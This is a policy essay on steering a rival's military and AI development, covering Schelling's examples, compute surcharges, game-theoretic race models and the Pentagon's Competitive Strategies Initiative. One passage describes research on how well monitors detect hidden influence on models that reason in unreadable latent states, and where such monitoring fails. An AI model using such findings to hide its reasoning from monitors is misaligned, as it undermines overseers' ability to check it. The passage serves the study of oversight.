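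Some military equipment is good for both sides. Schelling mentions devices that prevent nuclear accidents or reduce the false alarms that might start a war. The United States would want its rival to have these even if they took no money away from weapons, and might buy them for a rival that could not afford them.

Schelling noticed that threatening such a capability could still make sense. In his example, the United States threatens to feed false signals into the rival's warning system, which might provoke the rival into a nuclear attack that neither side wants. The rival spends money to make the system less easily triggered, and cuts its ground forces or missiles to pay for it. Prompted by another economist's comment, Schelling acknowledged in a footnote that the example was extreme.

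The scheme works only if the rival will pay almost any price to defend its warning system. If defending it becomes too expensive, the rival gives up the capability and spends the money on something else, and both outcomes hurt the United States. Even a rival that keeps spending may end up with a somewhat worse warning system than before, and the United States would have to decide whether fewer Soviet missiles were worth that.

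Threats to a rival's population raise similar problems. Schelling wanted defence against them to be affordable for the rival but expensive enough to take resources from its other forces, as air defence did in Germany during the Second World War. But the rival can instead build weapons that threaten the other side's cities. It may have little preference between the two responses, and both countries may end up with the offensive weapons they wanted to avoid.

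A subsidy avoids some of these dangers because it makes a particular option more attractive, whereas the device drives the rival away from one option and lets it choose among all the others. Suppose the United States had offered to pay 21 cents toward each fully protected missile instead of building its device. Fifty of them would then cost the rival $99.50, less than the $100 it planned to spend on partly protected missiles and the $106 it would spend on the unprotected force. The United States would have halved the rival's first-strike force for $10.50. Schelling thought that a cash subsidy like this could leave the United States better off.

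A subsidy also has a weakness, because the income effect works in the rival's favour. If the rival would have bought the protected missiles anyway, the money lets it buy more of something else. An American president would also have to justify to Congress paying for an enemy's missiles.

The closest AI equivalent of a false-alarm device may be a method that reassures both sides. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of safety research. It finds that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and on verification mechanisms, which let countries check claims about each other's AI. It also suggests that a state could share a technique that stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, if sharing it revealed no sensitive information. But some safety methods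 also improve performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Sharing such a method might make a rival's AI both safer and more powerful.

### A surcharge on compute

An invented case, structured like Schelling's missile example, shows how a cost might affect a rival's choice of AI. A foreign laboratory has a fixed amount of work and three ways to do it. It can use a general agent that writes out its reasoning. It can build a set of narrow systems, which need less compute but many more engineers. Or it can use a general agent that reasons in internal states nobody can read directly, which saves compute but needs extra development. In this case, the narrow systems are the easiest to control and the agent with unreadable reasoning is the hardest. Another country then puts a surcharge on the laboratory's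 compute.

| Way of doing the work | Compute | Other costs | Total with no surcharge | Total with a 25% surcharge | Total with a 50% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with readable reasoning | 80 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Narrow systems | 40 | 70 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Agent with unreadable reasoning | 50 | 56 | 106 | 118.5 | 131 |

With no surcharge, the laboratory uses the readable agent. At 25% it switches to the unreadable one, and at 50% it switches to narrow systems. The two rates push the laboratory in opposite directions, though the government imposing the surcharge might expect a higher rate to do more of what a lower rate did. The choice at 50% is also fragile, because if engineers could cut the unreadable agent's other costs from 56 to 54, its total cost would be 129, less than that of the narrow systems.

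The surcharge also has an income effect. If the laboratory has only 100 units to spend, it has to do less work when prices rise. At a 25% surcharge, it could do about 84% of the original work with the unreadable agent. The surcharge would still reduce the total danger if that agent were less than 18.5% more dangerous than the readable one for the same work. Nobody knows how to measure that difference, so people who agreed on every figure in the table could still disagree about the policy.

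The United States briefly had a real surcharge when it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China by way of the United States, where the government could collect a 25% tariff. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been minimal. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it would stop the sales. Because so few chips were sold, the tariff is weak evidence of how laboratories respond to such a price.

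There are better grounds for thinking that expensive compute could encourage unreadable reasoning, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Thinking in Latents* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid the overhead of long written reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared the two kinds in versions of a small language model with about a billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the version with written reasoning got 62% right, and two latent versions got about 56%. On common-sense questions, the latent versions got 66% and 64%, against 63% for written reasoning. At that size, the cheaper latent method performs well enough that the price of compute could plausibly determine which method a developer chooses, though the gap might be larger at a frontier laboratory.

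It is less clear whether latent reasoning is harder to control. Ferreira and his colleagues trained their models to rely on hints that contained the correct answer, then tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's response. Reading the written steps helped in mathematics but much less on common-sense questions. The most consistently successful monitor examined the numbers inside the model as it produced its answer, which also worked for latent reasoning. A company can inspect its own model that way, but a foreign government usually cannot inspect it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports some reassuring experiments, which often recovered the expected reasoning steps from a latent model's internal states. The steps were less readily recovered when the model's answer was wrong, which is when an engineer would most want to see them.

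The example also assumes that the most controllable option needs the least compute. That is reasonable for narrow systems, but Bengio's Scientist AI becomes safer as its developer adds compute, and a second model that checks an agent's reasoning needs compute of its own. A surcharge would make both more expensive.

As with the missiles, a subsidy could avoid the problem. If another state published tools that cut the engineering cost of narrow systems by 11 units, those systems would cost the laboratory 99, less than either agent, without any surcharge. A controllable approach that needs a lot of compute would be harder to subsidise, because the laboratory could use the cheap chips to build another kind of AI.

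## What formal models of technology races predict

Schelling treated the rival as a buyer with a budget, but a state developing AI is also trying to succeed before its competitors do, and the fear of losing can change which risks it accepts. Game theorists model such races by specifying the players, the choices open to each and how much each values every outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. These models are relevant to steering because a state can influence several of their variables, including how far behind its rival is, what the rival knows and what the rival pays for compute.

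### The capable laggard

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states competing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, visible to both, and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At the third level of knowledge, the risk of disaster disappears.

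The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for both sides if there is a disaster, and −*e* for losing, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity. A state with an enmity of 0.9 thinks losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

The danger depends largely on what the laggard does. If each attempt with the weaker technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, then under the values the paper uses to compare close and unequal races, the leader has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster on each attempt, because it understands that technology well. The laggard is working at the limit of its knowledge, so it has only a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. A hostile enough laggard will take even that gamble, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose. The table shows how likely the whole race is to end in disaster.

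| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk while it is behind | Risk once it has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Gambles | 41% | 7% |

A laggard whose technology hardly works has no reason to gamble, however hostile it is. With a very hostile rival, the risk is therefore low when the rival is far behind, rises as it becomes capable enough to gamble, and falls again if it catches up. The fall follows from the model's assumption that knowledge makes any given level of performance safer, so a state that catches up becomes more careful as well as stronger.

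Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind would hold it where it is most dangerous. It might also make the rival more hostile, an effect the model leaves out because it treats enmity as fixed. The paper suggests that other countries could make such a race safer by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further away, but it warns against treating this as a general rule. Reducing enmity may work better, since enmity is the only quantity in the model that never reduces the danger when it rises.

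Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for similar behaviour in people. They analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a race in pairs. Safe development moved a player one step per round. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% limit than with a 60% limit, but found no difference. In an analysis they had not planned, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The opponent's choice had a strong effect, but the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy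 a rival's risk-taking than that they take more risks when they are behind. It also tested only risks that fell on the player who took them.

### When safer technology adds to the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how a safety improvement can backfire through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. A state that had been waiting or using a weaker version of a technology may start using the most powerful version once it becomes somewhat less dangerous.

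In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.3, a cautious attempt carries a 5% risk, and the risk of using the most powerful version available varies. The table shows the overall risk for a race that starts with one state ahead. Where the model allows several equilibria, the table uses the safest, as the paper does.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
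|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait until they are level, then use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | 17% |

Reducing the danger of the powerful version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Further improvement eventually helps, because once both states always use the powerful version, making it safer can only reduce the risk. But even if it became as safe as a cautious attempt, at 5%, the overall risk would be slightly above 5%, still higher than at the start. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is greater, because bitter rivals already use the most dangerous version.

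The paper gives autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might lead them to deploy the weapons while they were still quite dangerous. Similarly, if a state gave a rival a method for making general agents slightly more reliable, the rival could deploy those agents while they were still dangerous.

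The paper's alternative is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead. This is the closest these models come to channeling. Suppose that the powerful version carries a 16% risk, as in the bottom row, but researchers reduce the risk of a cautious attempt from 5% to 1%. The leader can then settle for the weaker version, the laggard waits, and the overall risk falls from 17% to under 2%. This is a best case, because two states that expected the worst of each other could still end up using the powerful version. It also requires a weaker version good enough to compete, which nobody has yet demonstrated for the controllable approaches to AI.

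### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard something for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when such a bargain would hold without a court or world government to enforce it. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Discoveries bring ordinary benefits, which are larger when only one state has the discovery. Any discovery may also be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

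Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The pact is self-enforcing if each state prefers keeping it to the race that would follow a breach.

In the paper's numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is transformative. The winner's payoff is then 1 per period and the loser's is −4. The pact works if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from it to keep sharing. If the loser's payoff is −1 instead of −4, the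 pact fails at every distance, again because the leader has too little to fear.

The right distance between the leader and the laggard depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, no pact works because each state wants the discoveries for itself.

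Paying a laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. A laggard that takes the money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. Expecting this, the laggard would resume racing before the payments stopped. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying sooner still, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, so the leader still has a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This happens when transformative AI is many discoveries away, or when accidents are likely or very damaging, because secret research is then not worth the expense.

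Under the pact, the rival would give up the dangerous technology and use the safer one, which is also the aim of channeling, but the pact requires the rival's consent. It is also hard to combine with a policy of holding the rival back. In the numerical example, if the leader used export controls to widen its lead from two discoveries to three, it would no longer have a reason to keep the pact, and the laggard would know that.

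The model also places ordinary and transformative AI in a single sequence of discoveries, so the leader has to be able to share the earlier ones without the later ones. That may be difficult in practice, because one general training method could help the laggard advance several steps at once.

### What rivals know about each other

How much a government reveals about its own AI could affect its rival's caution too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states. Each state has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Each unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit. A quantity called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in performance improves a state's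 chance of winning.

In the simplest case, any lead guarantees victory and both states know each other's capability. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.6, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can be completely safe. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If it is 0.1 ahead, the chance is about 83%.

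Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare this open race with one in which each state knows only its own capability. Openness allows states that discover they are far apart in capability to relax, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut corners to win. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, and to rise as the path becomes clearer, but they say it is difficult to measure. A government deciding whether to publish its AI results would therefore know that its choice affects safety, but might not know whether publishing would make the race safer or more dangerous.

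Their example of a dangerous secret race is the competition to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. But the example fits the model poorly, because states in the model make no systematic mistakes. They don't know exactly how capable their rival is, but they know how likely each level of capability is. American officials were badly wrong, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production encouraged the error. The other models assume even better information. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state sees exactly how much its rival knows. None of these models can show what happens when a state steers a rival by creating a false impression, or misreads the rival it is trying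 to steer.

### The price of compute and the number of competitors

The surcharge example in the previous section treated a laboratory as if it had no competitors. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute into a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces its chance of causing a disaster. If it spends *C* on performance and *S* on safety, the model gives:

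performance = B × C^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

*β* measures how quickly performance grows with the compute used for it, and *α* measures the same for safety. *θ* measures the safety-performance tradeoff, or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. When two identical developers face the same price, raising that price makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

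Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the cutoff for *θ* is 1. A developer has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and a price rise leads it to halve its compute for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, its systems become so much easier to make safe that the chance rises to about 59%. If *θ* is 0.5, the loss of safety work matters more, and the chance falls to about 46%. The three researchers had experimental evidence for the performance formula but much less for the safety one. They checked their claims by solving many numerical cases because the model was too complex for a general proof. Nobody can measure *θ* from current AI systems, so the model can't be used to predict whether more expensive chips would make a Chinese laboratory safer.

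It does show how helping one side can go wrong. A small subsidy to a single developer can make the race more dangerous, although a very large one makes it safe because the others can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues also find many cases in which it is better to subsidise the developer that worries less about a disaster, because subsidising the more worried one leads its reckless competitor to cut corners to keep up. Even if the American government considered its own companies more careful, it could not assume that giving them an advantage would reduce the total danger.

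The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

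A firm can have reason to join a race even when the winner should expect a net loss. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if there is no disaster, but there is a 30% chance of a disaster in which the winner gains nothing and every firm loses 300, including those that stayed out. The winner can expect 70 in gains and 90 in losses, a net loss of 20. A firm that stays out while others race still expects to lose 90. If joining gives it a one-in-three chance of winning and doesn't change the danger, it expects to lose only about 67, so it joins.

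Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of competitors is above the same critical value. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris 2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of them on safety. Cutting off compute could therefore make a small group of firms less safe. The school also says that a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and that a government project designed for safety could do the same. Either could influence rivals by example, without restricting them.

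### Where the models conflict

In the models of rival states, states take more risks when they have more to lose from a rival's victory, but the models differ on whether a close race is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very damaging. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A laggard can therefore be reckless in this model too, but near-equality is the worst position, as it is in the open race of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

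The models disagree because they assume different things about what a laggard gains by catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard learns to use the technology more safely. In the other two models, safety only slows a state down, so catching up improves its chance of winning but not its understanding. A Chinese laboratory held back by a shortage of chips may understand its systems as well as an American one does. Giving it more chips would make it a stronger competitor but might not make it more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that gaining hardware would have much the same effect as gaining knowledge, but this seems doubtful for chips alone. If the paper is wrong about this, the case for letting a hostile rival catch up is much weaker.

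The models also differ on secrecy. *The IAEA Solution* finds that a bargain can sometimes survive secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance, where disaster becomes possible once the leading system is more capable than current safety methods can handle. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain restraint, and a low level of danger can keep them racing forever. The finding about low danger fits with risk compensation. In one version of the model, both firms may keep racing even if safety methods improve almost as fast as AI can advance.

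### What the models leave out

Most of these models include either states or firms, but not both. The models of rival states treat each country as a single decision-maker, although Chinese ministries and American officials have limited control over how companies divide their compute. The Chicago model has competing firms but no rival governments. A government might accept a bargain that its companies had strong incentives to break, and none of these models can show how often that would happen.

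These models also rarely include a choice between approaches to AI. A developer usually follows a single path and chooses how fast to move or how much to spend on safety. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to AGI, the chance that AGI is safe depends on how long a state spends on safety research before deploying it. Such a model cannot represent a state that switches from general agents to narrow systems without slowing down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies verified restraint between countries, simulates a foreign response with the follower's research and safety plans fixed in advance, so the follower cannot react by changing its approach.

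The models also either leave out the government doing the steering or make it more disinterested than a real one would be. In the compute-pricing model, prices are set by an outsider who wants only to prevent a disaster, whereas the United States would also want to win the race. If making chips more expensive for China increased both the risk of disaster and America's chance of winning, the outsider would not raise the price, but an American president might.

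## What happened when the Pentagon tried to plan such strategies

A government that wanted to steer a rival would first have to get its own departments to agree on a plan. The US Defense Department attempted this between 1986 and 1990, when it turned the ideas in Marshall's 1972 report into a formal programme, the Competitive Strategies Initiative. Much of what is known about the programme comes from a 1990 review by Andre, who worked for a contractor hired by the programme's own office. He had some reason to be lenient but is often harsh, which makes his criticisms easier to trust than his praise.

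### The method

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced in February 1986 that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his remaining time in office. He wanted people throughout the department to work deliberately on shaping Soviet spending. Earlier officials had also tried to shape it, but mostly by instinct. Marshall recalled that in the cases he knew of, "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis".

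Planners had to look at least fifteen years ahead and think through a move, a response and a counter-response, because a move can look good until one considers the reply. Andre gives the example of the American decision to put several warheads on each long-range missile. The Soviets later did the same with larger missiles, and American planners began to worry about a surprise attack on their own launch sites.

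One of the programme's stated aims was channeling, for instance by making the Soviets concentrate on defence at the expense of offence. But only one of the eight criteria its office used to choose topics mentioned changing Soviet priorities, and a topic could meet that criterion without doing so. A topic also had to concern the military side of fighting a war, fit into ninety days of work and give every armed service a substantial interest in the result.

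### Two task forces

Task Force I, a group of fifteen, began work in July 1987 on how NATO could resist a Soviet invasion of Europe without nuclear weapons. It started with more than 100 Soviet weaknesses, reduced them to 38 possible points of leverage, and ended with four proposals. NATO would attack Soviet airfields, sending unmanned aircraft first. It would hit advancing forces from beyond the range of Soviet artillery, and disrupt Soviet commanders' system for controlling their troops. It would also prepare to launch offensives in several regions at once, because the Soviets feared a long war on many fronts. The heads of the intelligence agencies found the basic analysis sound except for the last proposal. Of the nine Soviet weaknesses behind it, they thought one was real, five existed only under certain conditions, and three did not exist.

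All four were ideas for fighting better. They might have led the Soviets to spend more on protecting airfields and command posts and less on tanks, but the task force had little time to study this because it spent most of its ninety days on what the United States would do. Andre puts its real planning horizon closer to five years than fifteen. The Heritage Foundation supported the programme but warned that the Soviets could fool the new weapons' sensors with decoys or smoke. It also expected them to build advanced weapons of their own, even at high cost. In that case the strategy would have drawn Soviet money toward the kind of weapon NATO hoped to rely on.

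Task Force II, which had nine members and started in July 1988, studied what the United States could achieve with accurate, long-range, non-nuclear weapons. One of its four proposals was to influence what the Soviets built by exploiting the way they researched, developed and acquired weapons. This came closer to channeling than anything else in the programme. The group asked for money to run a series of planning games with experts who could reason as Soviet planners would. Officials refused, saying there were only ninety days and they wanted the task force's own views.

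Most reviewers found the finished report too general and abstract to act on. According to Andre, the task force had listed goals and resources but had not explained how the resources would achieve the goals. The reviewers suggested handing the proposal about Soviet research to the department's acquisition officials. But a new administration had just taken office, and everyone seems to have dropped the subject. A plan to "encourage China to build narrow AI systems" would have the same defect unless it specified an action, a laboratory and a reason to expect that laboratory to respond as hoped.

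### The war games

In February 1988 the programme's governing council, which the defense secretary chaired, asked for a committee to test Task Force I's proposals within six months. The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the heads of the armed services, said its gaming experts were too busy, so the committee hired three outside organisations. Two ran computer models of a war in Europe, and the third ran two exercises in which people played the opposing sides. The committee compared a war fought with existing forces and plans against one in which NATO had the new weapons and new ways of using them. It measured success mainly by how far the front line moved.

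The committee concluded that the proposals would strengthen deterrence. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Officials to Push Ahead on Competitive Strategies Doctrine* (1988) reported that the games had "validated the potential advantages" of the approach and that Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, had given it preliminary approval. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the design of the simulations and titled its classified May 1990 report *Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies*.

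Andre complains that the auditors told the committee nothing it did not already know, which in effect concedes that they were right. The committee had introduced the new weapons and the new tactics together, so it was impossible to tell which had helped. It had no time to run the models repeatedly with different assumptions. It also had to leave out most secret weapons programmes, and it never asked what the department would have to give up to pay for the new forces.

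Planners would have learned little about steering a rival even from flawless games of this kind. The computer models estimated how a war would go with given forces, whereas steering depends on what the rival buys in peacetime. In one exercise, a team of specialists on the Soviet Union came closer to that question by considering which weapons the Soviets might acquire in response to Task Force I's proposals, as well as how they might fight. Many participants found this useful, but Andre does not report what the team decided to buy.

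Analysts in the defense secretary's office planned a better test, and in February 1989 the department released $600,000 for it. They planned to separate the contributions of the weapons first, then add Soviet countermeasures. That June the analyst in charge wrote that larger questions, such as cost, had to wait "until we know if the initial analysis is of any value". Her superior was willing to go on to the countermeasures, but he stopped the work before that stage began, apparently because almost nobody in the department was still pursuing competitive strategies. The Joint Staff considered Soviet reactions in a separate assessment. It saw some merit in the proposals but doubted that the country could afford the weapons or manufacture enough of them.

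### Why the programme faded

Much of the resistance was about money. Task Force I favored missiles, mines and unmanned aircraft, and said little about the piloted aircraft and other large systems the armed services most wanted. When Carlucci asked the services in February 1988 to leave room for its ideas in their budget plans, they became alarmed, and their chiefs argued, with some justification, that he was acting on preliminary results. According to the Heritage Foundation, early estimates put the cost at $15 billion to $60 billion over six years, and later ones at $20 billion to $25 billion a year beyond expected budgets.

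The chiefs were also defending their authority. The Los Angeles Times article *Joint Chiefs Held Trying to Scuttle Plan Backed by Bush*, based on internal documents and Pentagon sources, described them as quietly trying to "cripple or kill" a programme they considered meddling. Their vice chairman wanted its recommendations to go through the normal planning process, where the services could have blocked them.

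On 30 November 1988 William Taft, the deputy defense secretary, issued a memorandum suspending the use of secret weapons programmes in the games for the rest of the administration. It also required the games to reflect current war plans, which made little sense for a programme meant to imagine forces decades ahead. People close to the programme believed that the services and the Joint Staff had arranged the memorandum. Andre reports that independent sources later confirmed this, which matters because the people who first made the claim had lost the argument and had a motive to make it.

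George H. W. Bush had praised competitive strategies in two presidential debates that autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush May Slow ‘Star Wars,’ Reduce Size of Military* reported that he hoped the "untested plan" would help him choose what to cut from the defence budget. But his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, showed little interest at first. In March 1989 the head of an outside advisory panel sent Cheney a personal memorandum on the programme's future. Cheney's assistants initialled it, but the programme's staff later heard that nobody had passed it on to him. By late 1990 the programme's office had only one officer, five levels below the secretary. Ekman notes that Cheney's 1991 annual report dropped the term "competitive strategies" and said the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was dead as a military organisation.

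According to Andre, the council never recommended a decision that bore directly on the long-term competition with the Soviet Union, and no defense secretary made one while it existed. The council's discussions were useful but led only to more discussions. The programme provides no evidence on whether steering works, because the department never tried it. It does show that a government can adopt the idea at the highest level, assign capable people to it and still not act on the results.

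### The case in its favor

Andre nevertheless calls the programme "at least a qualified success". Officers developed new ways to combine air, land and sea forces, and the American command in Europe wrote its own plan for using the method. A member of the council said he and his colleagues had openly discussed strategic questions they might otherwise have avoided. At an early meeting, one intelligence chief said that, as far as he knew, the heads of the main defence intelligence agencies had never met as a group to discuss a major security issue.

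Ekman also collects the views of other defenders, who make larger claims with less support. John Battilega thought the programme was "probably effective" while the Soviet Union lasted. Daniel Goure praised the department for accepting the method, but conceded that one supposed success, Reagan's missile defence project (the Strategic Defense Initiative), had no explicit connection with it. Ekman adds, correctly, that the Soviet collapse cut the experiment short, but the department had largely abandoned the programme before the Eastern European governments fell in late 1989.

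Soviet newspapers and journals published scores of hostile articles about the programme between late 1987 and the following winter, and Andre suspects that the programme affected Moscow more than Washington. The articles suggest that Soviet officials were worried, or that they wanted the Americans to stop, but do not show that anyone in Moscow moved money from one weapon to another. The programme's staff thought the Soviets might respond more cheaply by proposing arms control limits on the weapons that troubled them most.

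### Predictability, intelligence and patience

The department's guidelines told planners to choose a specific opponent, preferably one rational enough to be predictable. The Soviet Union seemed ideal because Americans had been studying it for four decades, but the department struggled to find enough people who could reason like Soviet planners. The Soviet commanders who directed whole campaigns planned with considerable skill, but some members of Task Force I took time to learn this. They had assumed these commanders would be inflexible because Soviet units showed little initiative in battle. The task forces paid even less attention to other countries. A planner concerned with Chinese AI would need to understand ministries and companies that choose for different reasons, and third countries whose laboratories might supply or overtake them.

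The intelligence agencies listed Soviet weaknesses well, but they were more used to estimating what the Soviets could do than explaining why they would do it. In July 1988 the programme's leaders asked them for a paper that would begin with politics and the economy and describe several possible Soviet futures over at least fifteen years, rather than give a single best estimate. The analysts returned with an outline that began with military doctrine and treated politics almost as an afterthought. They never completed a satisfactory version, and the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed little more than a year after the request.

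Patience may be the hardest requirement for an elected government to meet. Andre compares the work to mining for diamonds rather than coal, because finding something valuable may take years. But he also thinks that planners need occasional early decisions to keep officials interested, and that they lacked good ways to measure partway through whether a strategy was succeeding. The council met for only sixteen months, and the department had three secretaries in less than two years.

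AI planners could plan over a much shorter period, which would require less patience but leave less time for the rest of the work. Early in the programme, Weinberger asked for a list of the main tasks American forces had to be able to perform. The armed services disagreed about which of them should perform which tasks, and the Joint Staff took sixteen months to get from its first draft to its final one.

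## Cases claimed as successes

The Pentagon's programme never led to a decision aimed at Soviet spending, so advocates of competitive strategy cite other examples. Two of the best known advocates, Andrew Krepinevich and Thomas Mahnken, are American defence analysts who have each run the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington. They and others argue that American bombers led the Soviet Union to spend money on air defence, that American submarine hunters pushed the Soviet navy back toward its own coast, and that a missile defence project convinced Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. Other examples come from Britain's naval rivalry with Germany before 1914 and the bombing of Germany in the Second World War.

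In judging these cases, it helps to ask whether the state intended the effect, whether its rival spent money differently as a result, which side paid more, and whether the rival became less dangerous. Making a rival pay more is not enough to count as channeling.

### Bombers and Soviet air defence

By the 1960s, American officials were certainly thinking about what their bombers would cost the Soviets. In January 1966, Ekman writes, McNamara gave this cost as part of his reason for buying bombers, and Schlesinger made a similar case for the B-1 eight years later. But the United States had already bought many of its bombers by then. The Air Force received its last B-52 in 1962 and retired its last B-47 bombers in 1966.

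Advocates usually take their figure for the Soviet cost from Defense Secretary Weinberger. By Ekman's account, Weinberger's annual report of January 1987 put Soviet spending on surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion. For comparison, Ekman estimated that the United States had spent about $128 billion in 1987 dollars on buying its bombers and the tankers that refueled them. If both figures are right, the United States spent slightly more on these aircraft than the Soviet Union spent on the missiles.

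Neither figure is complete. Ekman's leaves out crews, bases, upgrades and daily operations. Weinberger's leaves out radars, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least fifteen types of aircraft. It is also unclear exactly what he was counting, because a few weeks earlier the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *"Final Coordination" Draft of the FY 1988 Annual Defense Report* (1986) had given "over $100 billion" as the cost of the whole air defence network. American analysts generally priced Soviet equipment at what it would have cost to make in the United States, which is a poor measure of what the Soviets had to give up to make it.

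Even accurate totals would not show what the strategy achieved, because each side had other reasons to spend, and nobody knows how much it would have spent anyway. Suppose the Soviets would have spent 80% of their $120 billion without any American attempt to influence them, and the United States would have bought 95% of its bombers anyway to deter a nuclear attack. The strategy then cost the United States $6.4 billion and imposed $24 billion in costs on the Soviets. If the two percentages are swapped, it cost $25.6 billion and imposed $6 billion.

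There is good reason to think the Soviet one was high. Ekman, citing the political scientist Stephen Rosen, accepts that the Soviet air defence service might have secured the money whatever the United States did. Changes in the American bomber force support this view. The Air Force had built about 2,000 B-47s alone, but by early 1987 the United States had only 342 nuclear-armed bombers of all kinds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had kept building the world's largest air defence network. The newer bombers were harder to stop, so a smaller fleet could still justify some of the expense, but a ministry mainly responding to the threat would probably have cut back at some point.

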